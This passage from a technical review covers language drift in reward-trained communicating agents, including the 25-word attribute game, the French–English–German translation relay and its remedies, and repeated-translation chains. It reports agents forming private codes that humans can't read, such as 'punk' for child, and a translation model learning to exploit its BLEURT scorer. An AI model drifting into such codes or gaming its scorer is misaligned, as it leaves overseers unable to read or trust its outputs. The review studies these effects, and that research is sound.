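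Sullivan and Koller applied a similar test to reasoning models. In two of the three models, separately trained copies were worse at following one another's reasoning after reward training than after training on worked examples.

### A code of 25 words

Lu and colleagues used a game with exactly one correct message for each object, so the speaker's strategy can't confound the result. An object has five properties with five possible values each, which makes 5<sup>5</sup> = 3,125 objects. The vocabulary has 25 words, one for each value of each property. The speaker sends five words in a fixed order, and the listener must reconstruct the object. If words 1 to 5 belong to the first property, words 6 to 10 to the second and so on, the correct message for an object with the values 2, 4, 1, 5 and 3 is "2 9 11 20 23".

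Two scores track the agents. The language score is the share of words in the speaker's messages that match the code, and the task score is the share of properties that the listener reconstructs correctly:

$$\text{LS}=\frac{1}{5N}\sum_{o}\sum_{l=1}^{5}\big[s(o)_l=L(o)_l\big],\qquad \text{TS}=\frac{1}{5N}\sum_{o}\sum_{l=1}^{5}\big[r(s(o))_l=o_l\big]$$

*N* is the number of test objects, *L*(*o*) is the correct message for object *o*, *s*(*o*) is the speaker's message and *r*(*s*(*o*)) is the listener's reconstruction. An equation in square brackets counts as 1 if it is true and 0 if it is false.

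The agents first learnt the code from 10 objects with correct messages and then practised for reward on 30 others. The team tested them on the remaining objects, about 3,100. Both scores started at around 65 per cent and rose during reward training, but the task score ended higher than the language score. The listener must therefore have reconstructed some properties correctly from wrong words. For example, if the language score were 80 per cent and the task score 90, the listener would have done this for at least 10 per cent of the properties, because it could have reconstructed at most 80 per cent from correct words.

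Lucky guesses could account for part of the gap, since a listener that ignored a wrong word and guessed would be right one time in five. But equal scores would not rule out drift, because the listener might misread some correct words and succeed with an equal number of wrong ones.

The language score also does not separate word order from meaning. If a speaker sent the example message backwards, as "23 20 11 9 2", only the middle word would be in its proper place and the score would be 20 per cent. Anyone who knew the code could still recover the object, because each word belongs to just one value. Under the 2020 taxonomy, this would be structural drift with every meaning intact.

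Task success is a poor measure of language. Agents that had never learnt the code had a language score close to zero, but their task score on the test objects was only slightly lower than that of the pretrained agents.

### Drift where the code was poorly learnt

The pretrained speaker's language score rose during reward training, so its messages moved closer to the code on average. Lowe and colleagues saw how this can happen in a similar game with ten words. Agents that had first learnt four of the words from examples then gave sensible meanings to unfamiliar ones during reward training. The four known words already had meanings, and to succeed the agents had to give each of the other words a different one.

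Individual words can still drift from their correct meanings. Lu and colleagues tracked one property value whose correct word was number 22. After pretraining, the speaker was most likely to use word 22 for this value, but during reward training it gradually switched to word 21, the correct word for another value of the same property. If the speaker used word 21 for both values, the listener could no longer tell them apart by that word, but if it had swapped the two words, no information would be lost. The published curves follow only one value, so they don't show which happened.

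The team kept the pretraining set to 10 objects because, with more, the agents solved the game in the correct code and did not drift. With 10 objects drawn at random, two or three of the 25 words would typically never appear, and many others would appear only once or twice. The lack of drift with larger sets fits Proposition 1, under which a meaning can reverse only if one of the agents starts out mostly wrong about it.

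Researchers can also check for drift in real English colour names, using records of how people use them in place of an exact code. Zhang, Ürker and colleagues (2026), in *Modeling Human-Like Color Naming Behavior in Context*, again measured drift as the average distance between the agents' typical colour for a word and people's. Reward training raised success from 87 to 94 per cent and drift from 10.3 to 39.7. In Zhang and colleagues' 2025 version of the game, one agent switched from "brown" to "teal" for a shade that people called "mauve".

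Part of that rise in drift may come from a change in vocabulary. The agents used about 14 words before reward training and 32 afterwards, and the new ones were probably rare words that they had barely learnt. The 2026 study allows a better comparison, because the team pretrained some agents on repeated examples of rare words, so that each word appeared at least 200 times. These agents used about 36 words before reward training and 43 afterwards. Their drift rose from 12.2 to 27.1, which is still a large increase but much smaller than that of agents pretrained without the repeated examples.

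Training the speaker with 30 listeners in turn instead of one did not reduce drift. With 30 listeners and no extra practice, drift reached 49.2, although each word covered a more compact range of colours. In MiniRTS, sharing a listener among several speakers seems to have reduced drift, but those speakers played by different rules from one another. The 30 listeners all played the same colour game, which may be why they did little to prevent drift.

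### What English adds

Games with a known code can prove that a kind of drift is possible. In the button game, reward training can reverse a code without lowering the reward, and in the attribute game, agents succeed with words that are definitely wrong. Neither game can show how often this would happen in English. Lu and colleagues point out that their game has no ambiguous words and an unrealistic distribution of words, and warn against drawing too many conclusions from it. Every word is equally common in the full set of objects, whereas English has many rare words, which the colour experiments suggest are especially likely to drift.

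In the attribute game, each object has a single correct message, so researchers can count departures from it. This isn't enough in English, where a paraphrase can also be correct. The attribute game also leaves no room for pragmatic drift, because the correct message already names every property of the object and the speaker can't convey anything extra without using a wrong word.

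## The French–English–German translation relay

Lee and colleagues wanted a game in which agents write ordinary English and researchers know what every message should mean. They chose two-step translation, from French to English and then to German, with a reward that depends only on the German. The researchers have a human English version of each sentence, so they can check how the agents' English changes.

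### One round of the game

Agent A, the speaker, reads a French sentence and writes an English message by sampling one token at a time. Agent B, the listener, sees only that message. It assigns a probability to each word of the correct German sentence, given the message and the German words before it. The logarithms of these probabilities add up to A's reward:

$$R=\log p_B(\text{De}\mid \widehat{\text{En}})$$

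Here De is the correct German sentence and Ên is A's message. The reward is about −6.9 if B gives the correct German a probability of 1 in 1,000, and about −4.6 if B gives it 1 in 100. B therefore doesn't have to produce a translation for A to earn a reward during training. B produces one only when the researchers test the pair.

Both agents learn from each round, but in different ways. B learns as any translation model does, by adjusting its weights to make the correct German more probable after the message it has just received. This makes it a joint listener. A learns by REINFORCE. A small additional network estimates at each word what the final reward will be, and the update for word *w*<sub>t</sub> follows the gradient of

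$$(R-\bar R_t)\,\log p_A(w_t\mid w_{<t},\text{Fr})$$

where R̄<sub>t</sub> is that estimate. Lee and colleagues also gave A an entropy bonus.

### Why photo captions

A and B first learnt to translate separately, A from French to English and B from English to German, on TED talk transcripts from the IWSLT collection. Reward training then used photo captions from the Multi30k collection. The basic version of this stage did not use the human English captions, which the researchers kept for evaluation.

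In *Multi30K*, Elliott, Frank and colleagues (2016) took 31,014 photographs that already had English captions, chose one caption for each, and paid professional translators to put it into German. A year later, twelve crowdworkers translated the same English captions into French, as Elliott, Barrault and colleagues (2017) report in *Findings of the Second Shared Task on Multimodal Machine Translation and Multilingual Image Description*. The French and German sentences therefore share an English original, which serves as the reference for A's message.

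This gives researchers two BLEU scores for every test. One compares A's message with the original English caption, and the other B's German with the human German. If the German score rises while the English score falls, the agents are getting better at the task and their messages are moving away from the human English. Researchers can't check a negotiation this way because there is no reference sentence for what an agent should have written at a given turn.

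Lee and colleagues had to cap each message at the length of the French sentence to make the English score useful. B learns where to end a sentence from the human German translations, but A has no such examples during reward training and is not penalized for continuing. Without the cap, a perfect twelve-word translation followed by twelve repeats of "table" would get a low BLEU score. Lu and colleagues later found that the cap slows drift but does not stop it.

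### What task reward did to the English

| Training | French–English BLEU | French–German BLEU |
|---|---|---|
| Pretraining only | 27.18 | 16.30 |
| A frozen, B trained on captions | 27.18 | 22.37 |
| Both trained, task reward only | 12.38 (0.67) | 24.51 (1.48) |
| Direct French–German model | – | 30.73 |

*Figures in brackets are standard deviations over three training runs.*

Training both agents for reward raised the German score by 8.2 points and cut the English score by more than half. The team stopped each run when its German score on a separate set of captions peaked, so the English score was measured when the agents were most successful.

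Most of the German improvement came from training B. When the researchers froze A and trained only B, the German score rose by 6.1 points, about three quarters of the full gain. B had previously learnt from talks, and it now had thousands of captions to learn from. Letting A change as well added only 2.1 points, not much more than the standard deviation of 1.5 between runs, and lowered the English score by nearly 15 points.

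The direct model had the same architecture as the agents and learnt to translate French captions straight into German. Lee and colleagues treat its score of 30.73 as an upper bound on what the relay could achieve with the available data. The relay could in principle exceed it, since its agents had also learnt from the talks. The team also tried to improve the pretrained pair by having A write several English versions and B combine them. This raised the German score only to 16.95, so a single poor draft from A was not the main problem.

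In *Submission for #97* (2019), the GitHub user JACKHAHA363 rebuilt the task-reward experiment from an earlier version of the paper and again observed drift. The scores depended on the settings, and after a search over the learning rate and the size of the entropy bonus, the rebuilt agents did somewhat better than the originals. A reviewer highlighted the reproduction's finding that the reward had to be adjusted for sentence length, which the original paper did not mention. Otherwise, a long German sentence produces a lower reward than a short one, however good A's message is. The reproduction did not cover the remedies that Lee and colleagues went on to test.

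### An old man and a "punk"

One caption shows what these scores mean in practice:

| Step | Text |
|---|---|
| French given to A | un vieil homme vêtu d'une veste noire regarde sur la table |
| Human English | an old man wearing a black jacket is looking on the table |
| A's message after reward training | a old teaching black watching on the table table table table table table |
| B's German | ein älterer mann in einem schwarzen hemd schaut auf den tisch |
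| Human German | ein alter mann in einer schwarzen jacke blickt auf den tisch |

B's German means "an older man in a black shirt is looking at the table". It is fluent, and its only error is "shirt" instead of "jacket". The English message contains neither "man" nor "jacket", and "table" probably repeats because A kept writing until it reached the length cap.

It is less clear how B arrived at "mann". Lu and colleagues cite "an old teaching" as an example of semantic drift, in which "teaching" has come to mean "man". But B might have inferred "mann" from the rest of the message, because it had read thousands of captions and an old person in a black garment is often a man. Other messages containing "teaching" could show which explanation is right, but Lee and colleagues give no other examples.

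Another caption described an American football player in red and white talking to a coach. A's message began "a player football american", which follows the order of the French phrase "joueur de football américain" almost word for word. In B's German, the player was talking to another player in a red shirt, so the white and the coach were both lost. The agents were therefore losing information, even if their odd English worked partly as a private code.

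The word "punk" provides better evidence of a changed meaning. In one of the trained models, A wrote "a punk sitting sitting on on a broken" for a child sitting on a rock, and B produced exactly the human German, "ein kind sitzt auf einem felsen". The same A used "punk" in 15 of the 35 development captions whose English reference contained "child". It also wrote "a punk" for a toddler eating a snack. B's German correctly described a child sitting at a table but wrongly said the child was reading a book. Lee and colleagues found no link between "punk" and "child" in any of the training data, so the agents must have acquired it during reward training.

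Joint training can produce such a link from a single accident, even if neither agent has used the word that way before. Suppose A samples "punk" for the French "enfant". B receives the message with the correct German, and its update makes "kind" more probable after "punk". The next time A writes "punk" for a child, its reward is a little higher than it would have been without that update, so A becomes more likely to repeat the word.

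Fifteen cases make a slip unlikely, but they don't show that B had learned to read "punk" as "child". In a caption about someone sitting on a rock, B might guess "kind" (German for "child") from the rest of the sentence. A stronger test would be to give B a human sentence about an actual punk, with a leather jacket and a mohawk, and check whether the German mentioned a child. It would also help to know what A wrote in the other 20 cases. If it was usually "child", then "punk" had become a synonym and "child" had kept its meaning.

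### Rewards for probable English and for matching pictures

Lee and colleagues then tested whether additional rewards would keep A's messages in English. The full reward was

$$R=\log p_B(\text{De}\mid \widehat{\text{En}})+\beta_{LM}\log p_{LM}(\widehat{\text{En}})+\beta_G\log p_G(\text{Img}\mid \widehat{\text{En}})$$

The second term is the log-likelihood of the message under a language model. The third comes from a picture ranker, a separate model already trained to match photographs with English captions. It is high if the message fits the photograph that the caption describes. Only the ranker sees this photograph, not A or B. The two weights β set how much these terms count, and setting one to zero removes its term.

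The team trained language models on Wikipedia articles (WikiText-103), on two collections of photo captions (MS COCO and Flickr30k), and on all three together, and tested each with and without the picture reward.

| Language-model reward | English BLEU | English BLEU with pictures | German BLEU | German BLEU with pictures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 12.38 (0.67) | 14.20 (1.58) | 24.51 (1.48) | 26.23 (1.08) |
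| Wikipedia | 21.63 (1.25) | 23.65 (1.91) | 26.88 (0.12) | 27.87 (0.15) |
| MS COCO captions | 25.05 (1.40) | 26.24 (0.28) | 27.66 (0.34) | 27.86 (0.24) |
| Flickr30k captions | 24.85 (1.14) | 25.99 (1.62) | 27.60 (0.27) | 27.82 (0.41) |
| All three | 23.60 (1.05) | 24.75 (0.40) | 27.67 (0.39) | 28.08 (0.73) |

*Each figure is an average over three runs, with the standard deviation in brackets.*

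The language-model reward had a much larger effect than the picture reward. Even a model trained on Wikipedia recovered 9 of the 15 lost BLEU points, and models trained on captions recovered over 12. The picture reward alone recovered fewer than 2. Lee and colleagues are not surprised, because BLEU mainly measures surface form. A message with the right nouns in the wrong order can match the photograph but share few word sequences with the caption.

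The German scores improved too, even though part of A's reward now depended on something other than the German. Lee and colleagues suggest that the added rewards narrow the range of possible codes to a more stable one. B's initial knowledge of human English probably also helps, since it stays useful only as long as A keeps writing human English.

Adding pictures to a language-model reward raised the English score by 2.0 points with the Wikipedia model and by 1.1 or 1.2 with the others. Lee and colleagues compared the messages sentence by sentence, using the median of the three runs for each condition, and found a significant difference (*p* < 0.02) every time. This shows that the two trained models in each comparison differ, but a new pair of runs might reverse the result, because the standard deviations between runs are often as large as the gain. The stronger evidence for the gain is that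 the score rose in all five comparisons.

Another worry is that the picture ranker, which was trained on English captions, might have helped simply by adding more English. Lee and colleagues respond that the pictures still helped when the language model was trained on all three corpora, and so on far more text than the ranker. But that model was not the strongest text-only alternative. It kept A closer to the references than the Wikipedia model did, but less close than either caption model, presumably because the encyclopaedia outweighed the captions. The Flickr30k row is a better test because the ranker was also trained on Flickr30k, so it added pictures but no new source of English. The score rose by 1.1 points, which is suggestive at best given standard deviations of 1.1 and 1.6.

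These rewards also bring caption English into the training. Multi30k takes its English captions from Flickr30k, so a reward based on Flickr30k indirectly guides A with the same kind of sentence that the evaluation uses. The Wikipedia rows are closer to the case where a researcher has no examples of the right messages, though the version with pictures still depends on a ranker trained on captions.

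### More probable, but further from the reference

Lee and colleagues also measured the negative log-likelihood (NLL) of A's messages under the Wikipedia language model; a lower NLL means the model finds the English more probable. With task reward alone, NLL rose sharply, as one would expect of messages like "table table table". Adding the language-model reward kept it low. Agents with this reward but no picture reward had a slightly lower NLL than agents with both, but their messages were further from the human captions, as measured by BLEU.

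The caption about the old man shows how this can happen. With the language-model reward alone, A wrote "a old man in a jacket looking on the table", followed by a full stop and two stray quotation marks. This is much closer to English than "a old teaching black watching", but it leaves out the jacket's colour, as does B's German. With the picture reward added, A wrote "an old man in a black jacket looking on the table", and B's German included the black jacket.

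A language model scores a message without the French sentence or the photograph, so it can't penalise the message for leaving out a colour. It may even give the message a higher score for the omission, since every extra content word is another word to predict. The picture ranker can penalise the omission, at least in principle, because a message that mentions a black jacket fits this photograph better than one that mentions just a jacket.

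This is the relay's most useful result for measuring drift, although the effect is modest. Lee and colleagues write that the agents without pictures drifted "much more" from English, but with the Wikipedia reward the final scores are 21.63 and 23.65. The low NLL is also weaker evidence of good English than it seems. The team measured it with a model trained on Wikipedia, and the reward came from a model trained on the same corpus, so the agents had been optimised for something very close to the final measure.

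### Which words went missing

Word counts support the same reading. In human English, a few words such as "the" and "a" are extremely common and most words are rare. Task reward flattened this pattern. On the Multi30k development captions, agent A used 3,197 different tokens after reward training, compared with 2,867 after pretraining and 3,046 in the human captions. But each message contained fewer different tokens, an average of 9.2 compared with 12.0 after pretraining. Roughly a third of the tokens in a message repeated an earlier one, up from about an eighth before reward training.

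Lee and colleagues suggest that A dropped frequent words because they do little to distinguish one sentence from another. "The" appears in captions of every kind, so it barely helps B predict the German sentence. The entropy bonus may also have contributed, because it directly rewards A for spreading its choices over more words. The paper does not include a run without the bonus, so the two causes are hard to separate.

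The language-model reward pushed the pattern too far the other way. Agent A used only 2,438 different tokens and relied heavily on the most common ones. In a test on the talks, the quotation mark was its second most frequent token, probably because quotation marks are common in language models' training text. Adding the picture reward moved the quotation mark out of the twenty most frequent tokens.

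The team also calculated, for different parts of speech, how often A produced the exact word used in the human English. This test used development sentences from the talks.

| Reward | "To" | Full stop | Determiners | Nouns | Verbs | Adjectives | Adverbs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Task only | 22 | 36 | 57 | 38 | 17 | 32 | 26 |
| Task and language model | 55 | 84 | 72 | 39 | 18 | 21 | 25 |
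| Task, language model and pictures | 62 | 88 | 74 | 43 | 26 | 33 | 29 |

*Percentage of the reference words of each type that also appear in A's message.*

Lee and colleagues conclude that task reward damaged function words most, because B needs the content words to produce the right German. The table supports this only through the comparison between training with and without the language-model reward. With task reward alone, A still produced 57 per cent of determiners such as "the" and "a", but just 17 per cent of verbs. Adding the language-model reward more than doubled the figures for "to" and the full stop but hardly changed those for nouns and verbs. The paper gives no figures for the agent before reward training, so readers can't tell how much of each type was lost.

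The second and third rows show that adding pictures made little difference to determiners and full stops, but raised verbs from 18 to 26 per cent and adjectives from 21 to 33. With the language-model reward alone, adjectives had fallen below their level under the task reward, which fits the missing "black". The language-model reward mainly restored grammar, and the picture reward mainly restored content. This is good evidence that structural and semantic drift can respond to different pressures, even though BLEU, the relay's main score, mixes them together. The figures are undercounts, because an exact match treats "kid" for "child" as a failure.

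### What the relay leaves out

The agents were small even for 2019. Each had one recurrent layer of 256 units in each of its encoder and decoder, and was first trained on talks that had little in common with captions. Some of the damage may have occurred because such networks break easily. Sullivan and Koller have since found drift in modern transformer models trained on outcome reward, so drift is not limited to small recurrent networks. But they set aside cases in which a model merely repeats one token, and focus on new usage that is internally consistent. By that standard, "punk" is the relevant example from the relay, while "table table table" may be a different phenomenon.

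The sentences are also simple. The English captions average 11.9 words, and nearly all describe things visible in a photograph. A picture ranker suits such sentences well but would be less useful for promises, reasons or questions.

Each sentence has only one reference, which is not always the best translation of what A was given. The caption for the child on the rock reads "a child sitting on a rock formation", while the French has "un rocher", a rock. A perfect translation of the French would lose points for leaving out "formation". Similarly, B's "älterer" and "schaut" are good German translations, but they get no credit when the reference has "alter" and "blickt". This affects all the conditions, so a fall from 27 to 12 is still informative, but neither figure measures the share of messages a reader would find acceptable.

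No people judged the messages. If a bilingual reader had translated A's English into German in place of B, the result would have shown directly how much of the meaning a person could still understand. The team also did not test the trained B on English captions written by people. That test would have shown whether B had drifted as a listener too, or had learnt A's odd usage while still understanding ordinary English.

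The relay is least suited to detecting pragmatic drift, because a literal translation is always good enough. The professionals who wrote the German captions translated the English ones without seeing the photographs, so the original English caption contained everything they needed, and A can do its job by reconstructing it. In one English caption, a girl was "gliding" down the street, and the translator chose a German verb that means "to float". Someone else describing the same photograph in English wrote that she was skating. For the relay, "gliding" would be the better word, because it is more likely to lead B to the reference German.

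The relay also has no distractor, so a private hint could convey very little. One thing it could convey is grammatical gender, since French and German distinguish a male friend from a female one but English has only "friend". A could write "a friend" for a man and "one friend" for a woman, and B could learn the difference. Both phrases would be good English and true, and no ordinary reader would guess what they meant. But even this convention would gain the agents little, because the German translators had only "friend" to go on and would often have had to guess the sex themselves.

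## Repeating the relay with separate measures of grammar and meaning

Lee and colleagues scored the English step mainly with BLEU, which penalises a missing article much as it does a missing noun. In 2020 Lu and colleagues repeated the relay with similar small recurrent agents and the same talks and captions, but measured grammar and meaning separately. They also replaced policy gradients with a variant of the Gumbel-softmax estimator in which the listener receives only the top word at each position.

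### Three scores for the English

Lu and colleagues kept BLEU as the overall score. They measured structural drift by the negative log-likelihood (NLL) of the message under a language model trained on MS COCO photo captions. They measured semantic drift by testing whether a picture ranker could use the message to pick out the right photograph from among 19 distractors, where guessing would succeed 5 per cent of the time.

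| Training | German BLEU | English BLEU | NLL | Right picture (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pretraining only | 15.68 | 29.39 | 2.49 | 21.9 |
| Speaker frozen, listener trained | 22.02 | 29.39 | 2.49 | 21.9 |
| Both trained, task reward only | 27.11 | 14.50 | 5.33 | 9.7 |
| The same, with message length capped | 26.94 | 23.41 | 5.04 | 18.9 |
| Supervised self-play, α = 0.1 | 27.43 | 19.16 | 4.05 | 13.6 |
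| Supervised self-play, α = 1 | 27.35 | 29.73 | 2.59 | 23.7 |
| Supervised self-play, α = 5 | 24.64 | 30.84 | 2.51 | 23.5 |
| Seeded iterated learning | 28.29 | 29.40 | 2.15 | 21.7 |

*Averages over five runs, taken when the German score was at its best. A lower NLL means more typical English.*

Supervised self-play combines training on the task with continued training on the pretraining data, and α sets the weight of the latter. In seeded iterated learning, a copy of the speaker trains on the task, and then the speaker briefly trains to imitate the copy's messages. This cycle repeats.

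The NLL figures are presumably averages per token, since the total for a whole caption would be much larger. If they use natural logarithms, the language model was about as uncertain about each token of the pretrained speaker's English as if it were choosing among 12 equally likely tokens. Training with task reward alone raised that number to about 206.

The paper's text and its table of results differ on some figures. According to the text, unconstrained training gained 11.32 BLEU points in German and lost 10.2 in English, but the table implies an English loss of 14.9. The gain with the frozen speaker is 5.3 points in the text and 6.3 in the table. These figures may come from different settings or different points in training. The text and table both show a loss of 6.0 with capped messages and severe drift without the cap.

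Drift therefore doesn't depend on policy gradients, though the training method seems to affect how much occurs. Lee and colleagues also capped their messages and still lost 14.8 points of English. One suspect is their entropy bonus. Lu and colleagues tested a penalty that keeps the speaker's distribution *P* close to a caption model *Q*. Minimising it is the same as maximising

$$H(P)+\mathbb{E}_{P}[\log Q]$$

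where the first term is an entropy bonus and the second rewards probable text. With both terms, the agents did worse in German and in English than with task reward alone. Without the entropy term, they did better in both. This fits the suspicion, although the two studies differ in other ways too.

The table also shows that the agents didn't have to give up English to get better German. Letting the speaker adapt under task reward added about 5 points to the German score the listener could achieve alone, but made the English much worse. Seeded iterated learning added 6 points and left English BLEU unchanged.

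### Words made from fragments

The reward-trained speaker invented words such as "cfighting" and "acacgame". The agents' vocabulary consists of frequent pieces of text, called tokens, so a common word is a single token and a rare word takes several. The speaker picks tokens one at a time, and the task reward doesn't penalize it for joining tokens that don't belong together. Lu and colleagues observed that it paired them more or less at random when it encountered a rare word.

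Their samples show how the speakers handled the same captions:

| Human caption | Pretrained | Task reward only | Seeded iterated learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| a man in a green jacket is smiling | a green man in the green man | a man jacket green smiles | a man in the green jacket smiles |
| men wearing blue uniforms sit on a bus | men wearing black uniforms are sitting in a bus | men wearing blue uniforms sitting in a bus | men wearing blue uniforms are sitting in a bus |
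| the skiers are in front of the lodge | the health are in front of the bed | the ththare ahead the thth | the dataare are ahead of the datad |

*The messages in the third column each ended in a row of full stops, omitted here.*

"A man jacket green smiles" is poor English, but it mentions the jacket and the smile, which the pretrained speaker's sentence leaves out. In the second row, reward training corrected the colour of the uniforms. Reward training can thus improve a message's content while damaging its grammar. On average, though, the content also got worse, judging by the ranker, which found the right picture less than half as often as before.

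None of the speakers could name the skiers. The pretrained speaker, which was trained on talks that probably mention skiers rarely, wrote "health". The speaker from seeded iterated learning seems to have used "data" and "datad" as fillers, since "datad" also appears where another caption has burgers. The speaker from supervised self-play used "kind" as a filler, as in "a man doing the kind on a black barbecue". A language model should assign "kind" a higher probability than "thth", but a reader learns no more from it.

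### When likelihood and meaning part ways

In the unconstrained run, English BLEU, NLL and picture retrieval got worse together. A researcher who saw only that run might conclude that any one of these measures could replace the other two.

The other runs contradict this. Under seeded iterated learning, NLL improved by 11 per cent according to the text, or 14 per cent according to the table, while retrieval stayed flat. Supervised self-play with α = 1 had a slightly worse NLL than the pretrained speaker but better retrieval. When Lu and colleagues capped message length, NLL remained almost as bad as without the cap, yet the ranker found the right picture about twice as often. (The text says that the cap limited drift on all the measures, which doesn't fit the NLL in the table.)

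As the original relay had already suggested, then, a better likelihood isn't reliable evidence of better meaning. Some of the gain under seeded iterated learning may come from the speaker shifting from the style of talks to that of captions, which the language model was trained on.

Human judgments are weak evidence for the same pattern. Lu and colleagues asked 22 people to choose the better of two English versions of a caption. The judges preferred seeded iterated learning to the pretrained speaker 60 per cent of the time when they also saw the French, but only 41 per cent when they saw just the English and had to judge mainly by grammar and fluency. Seeded iterated learning nevertheless had the better NLL. Neither result is statistically significant, and the test with French had only about 30 judgments per pair of methods. The judges did clearly reject the speaker trained on task reward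 alone, preferring it to the pretrained speaker in 25 per cent of comparisons with the French and 16 per cent without.

Picture retrieval also has weaknesses. Even the pretrained speaker's messages led to the right photograph only 21.9 per cent of the time, and the results include no score for human captions, so it is hard to tell how much of the failure was due to the ranker. Bad form can also lower the score. A ranker trained on ordinary captions may work poorly on a message with a long row of full stops, which could be one reason why capping message length recovered so much of the lost score.

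With seeded iterated learning, the German score was 6 points higher than with a frozen speaker, but the English was no better by BLEU or retrieval. More regular English may be easier to translate, or the listener may have learnt what the speaker's fillers usually stood for. Giving the messages to a listener trained only on human captions would help to separate these explanations.

### Drift over a long run

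Lu and colleagues also stopped seeded iterated learning after 20,000, 40,000 or 60,000 steps and continued training with task reward alone. Each time, the English score fell sharply while the German score kept rising. A long period of good English did not make the agents more resistant to drift.

Supervised self-play can fail even while it is still running. In a follow-up, *Supervised Seeded Iterated Learning for Interactive Language Learning*, Lu, Singhal and colleagues (2020) trained the agents for longer and found that the English collapsed suddenly after about 150,000 steps. Researchers who stopped at 100,000 steps would have reported that the method worked. The collapse was reproducible, and a larger α only delayed it and lowered the German score.

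Early in training, the speaker's gradient for improving the German and its gradient for imitating human English pointed in unrelated directions. When the English collapsed, the two gradients began to oppose each other. The researchers suspect a mismatch between the talks used for imitation and the captions used for the task, but say the exact mechanism is unclear.

The follow-up also added RealNLL, which reverses the likelihood measure by scoring how probable human translations are under the speaker. A speaker that describes every dog with the same safe sentence could have an excellent NLL, but its RealNLL would be poor because it gives little probability to the many other things people write. Seeded iterated learning did much worse on RealNLL than supervised self-play, a weakness its low NLL had hidden. Training the copy on human data as well as the task, which combines the two methods,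 prevented the late collapse and gave the highest English BLEU. It also improved RealNLL, though not to the level of supervised self-play.

Other researchers later used the relay as a small benchmark for a method that periodically resets the agents towards their earlier weights. The agents recovered quickly after each reset and ended with a higher reward and less drift for the same number of training steps. This is further evidence that much of the drift was unnecessary for the task.

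### Larger models

No run of the French–English–German relay with large language models appears to have been published from 2024 to 2026. *Improving Low-Resource Machine Translation via Round-Trip Reinforcement Learning* (Attia and Fikri, 2026) is the nearest recent work. It used translation models with 600 million and 1.3 billion parameters, far larger than the relay's agents. A single model translated an English sentence into another language, such as Central Aymara or Dyula, and then back into English. The reward measured how closely the returned English matched the original, so it did not directly score the intermediate translation.

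Attia and Fikri recognised that the middle sentence could turn into nonsense, so they checked it against human translations and with separate language models, and found that it mostly improved. With the smaller model, its overlap score with the human translations rose from 24.4 to 28.1 for Central Aymara and from 18.0 to 22.5 for Dyula. Its likelihood under the separate language models rose in five of the six languages and fell very slightly in Bhojpuri.

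This is encouraging but a weaker test of drift than the relay. The training penalized moving away from a reference copy of the model and lasted only two passes through the data. Attia and Fikri also describe the training as applying to the translation back into English. If so, the middle sentence changed only because both directions share weights, and the reward did not directly reinforce any odd wording in it.

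The results were much worse when they scored the returned English with BLEURT, a neural network that rates translations. The reward went up while the quality of the Central Aymara collapsed, and they concluded that the model had learnt to exploit the scorer. In the original relay, the German improved as the English got worse, but here a high reward no longer meant that the message had got through.

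Reasoning models may also set up a relay themselves. *New Trends for Modern Machine Translation with Large Reasoning Models* (2025) describes models that translate from Irish to Chinese by first writing an English version, without being told to. If developers rewarded such a model only for the Chinese, its English version would play much the same role as the speaker's message in the relay.

### Repeated translation without training

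Meaning can also erode when no model is learning. In *LLM as a Broken Telephone*, Mohamed, Geng and colleagues (2025) had language models translate English documents into another language and back 100 times. The English of one news story remained readable throughout, but the events changed. In the original, a lorry driver was fined after slabs fell from his vehicle and wrecked a passing car. After ten round trips through Thai, a bus was fined. After a hundred, a small car received $50,000 in compensation because a rock had hit it.

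The damage depended on the language and the settings. With one model, the share of claims that still matched the original news article fell by an average of 0.4 percentage points per round trip through French and 1.8 through Thai. Stricter instructions to preserve the meaning reduced the loss, as did a temperature close to zero, which makes the model almost always choose its most probable next word. At that temperature, accuracy dipped slightly in the first two rounds and then stabilised.

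Geng, Mohamed and colleagues (2026), in *Markovian Generation Chains in Large Language Models*, explain why such chains can settle down. Each step applies the same rule *T* to the latest version of the text, with no memory of earlier versions. In drift, the input can stay the same while training changes the speaker's weights:

$$\text{chain: } s_{t+1}\sim T(\cdot\mid s_t)\qquad\qquad \text{drift: } m_k\sim \pi_{\theta_k}(\cdot\mid s)$$

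Here *s*<sub>t</sub> is the text after *t* rounds, and *m*<sub>k</sub> is the message the speaker sends for situation *s* after *k* training updates. If the model always picks its most probable word, the chain usually falls into a loop. For example, one model asked to rephrase "We begin with a prologue" kept switching between "begin" and "start". With random sampling, the chain can keep producing new sentences for much longer.

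Better models still make such errors, but theirs are harder to spot. *LLMs Corrupt Your Documents When You Delegate* (2026) examined repeated edits to documents. Deletions accounted for 70 to 73 per cent of the damage done by weaker models, but 22 to 27 per cent of that done by Claude Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6. The stronger models mostly altered content instead of deleting it, and a reader is less likely to notice a changed figure than a missing paragraph.

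### Telling an error from drift

The relay makes only one pass from French to German, so errors can't build up over many rounds, but it does have transmission errors. Before reward training, Lu and colleagues' listener scored 20.12 when it translated the human English captions and about 15.7 when it translated the speaker's English. The speaker's mistakes therefore lowered the score by more than 4 points before any drift had occurred.

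The simplest check is to give the speaker the same sentences before and after training. An error it already made before training can't be the result of the reward. In a chain without training, restarting from the original text removes the accumulated damage, whereas a drifted speaker will use its new wording for fresh sentences too.

A speaker that makes a new mistake after training may have developed a private code with its partner, or it may have forgotten a word. To tell which, researchers could give the message to both its trained partner and a listener trained only on human English. If only the partner recovers the meaning, the agents have probably adapted to each other. If neither does, the information is probably lost.

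One of Attia and Fikri's examples shows why a single mistranslation is not enough to establish drift. In the English source, the writer keeps dog treats on hand. Before training, the model's Friulian translation meant, according to the paper's gloss, that the writer keeps "the houses handy". After training, it had "the dogs' bells" instead, so one error replaced another. It would be drift if the model regularly used the Friulian word for "bells" to mean treats and had learnt to translate it back as "treats".

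## The two-picture guessing game and its automatic measures

In the guessing game that Lazaridou and colleagues built in 2020, a true and fluent sentence can still fail because it may describe the wrong picture just as well. This differs from the relay, where a faithful translation was always good enough.

### How the game works

The pictures come from Abstract Scenes, a collection of about 10,000 computer-made scenes, many of them featuring two children called Mike and Jenny. Each scene has about six captions written by people. The captions for one scene include "Jenny and Mike sit by a fire" and "Mike is scared of the bear". The team preferred these scenes to photographs because the captions of a photograph often repeat the same prominent detail. The captions of these scenes mention different characters and actions, which gives a speaker more to choose from.

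Each round is a referential game with a single distractor. Both agents receive +1 if the listener picks the target and −1 if it picks the distractor. The speaker learns from this reward by REINFORCE, while the listener learns by ordinary gradients because the target is available as a label during training.

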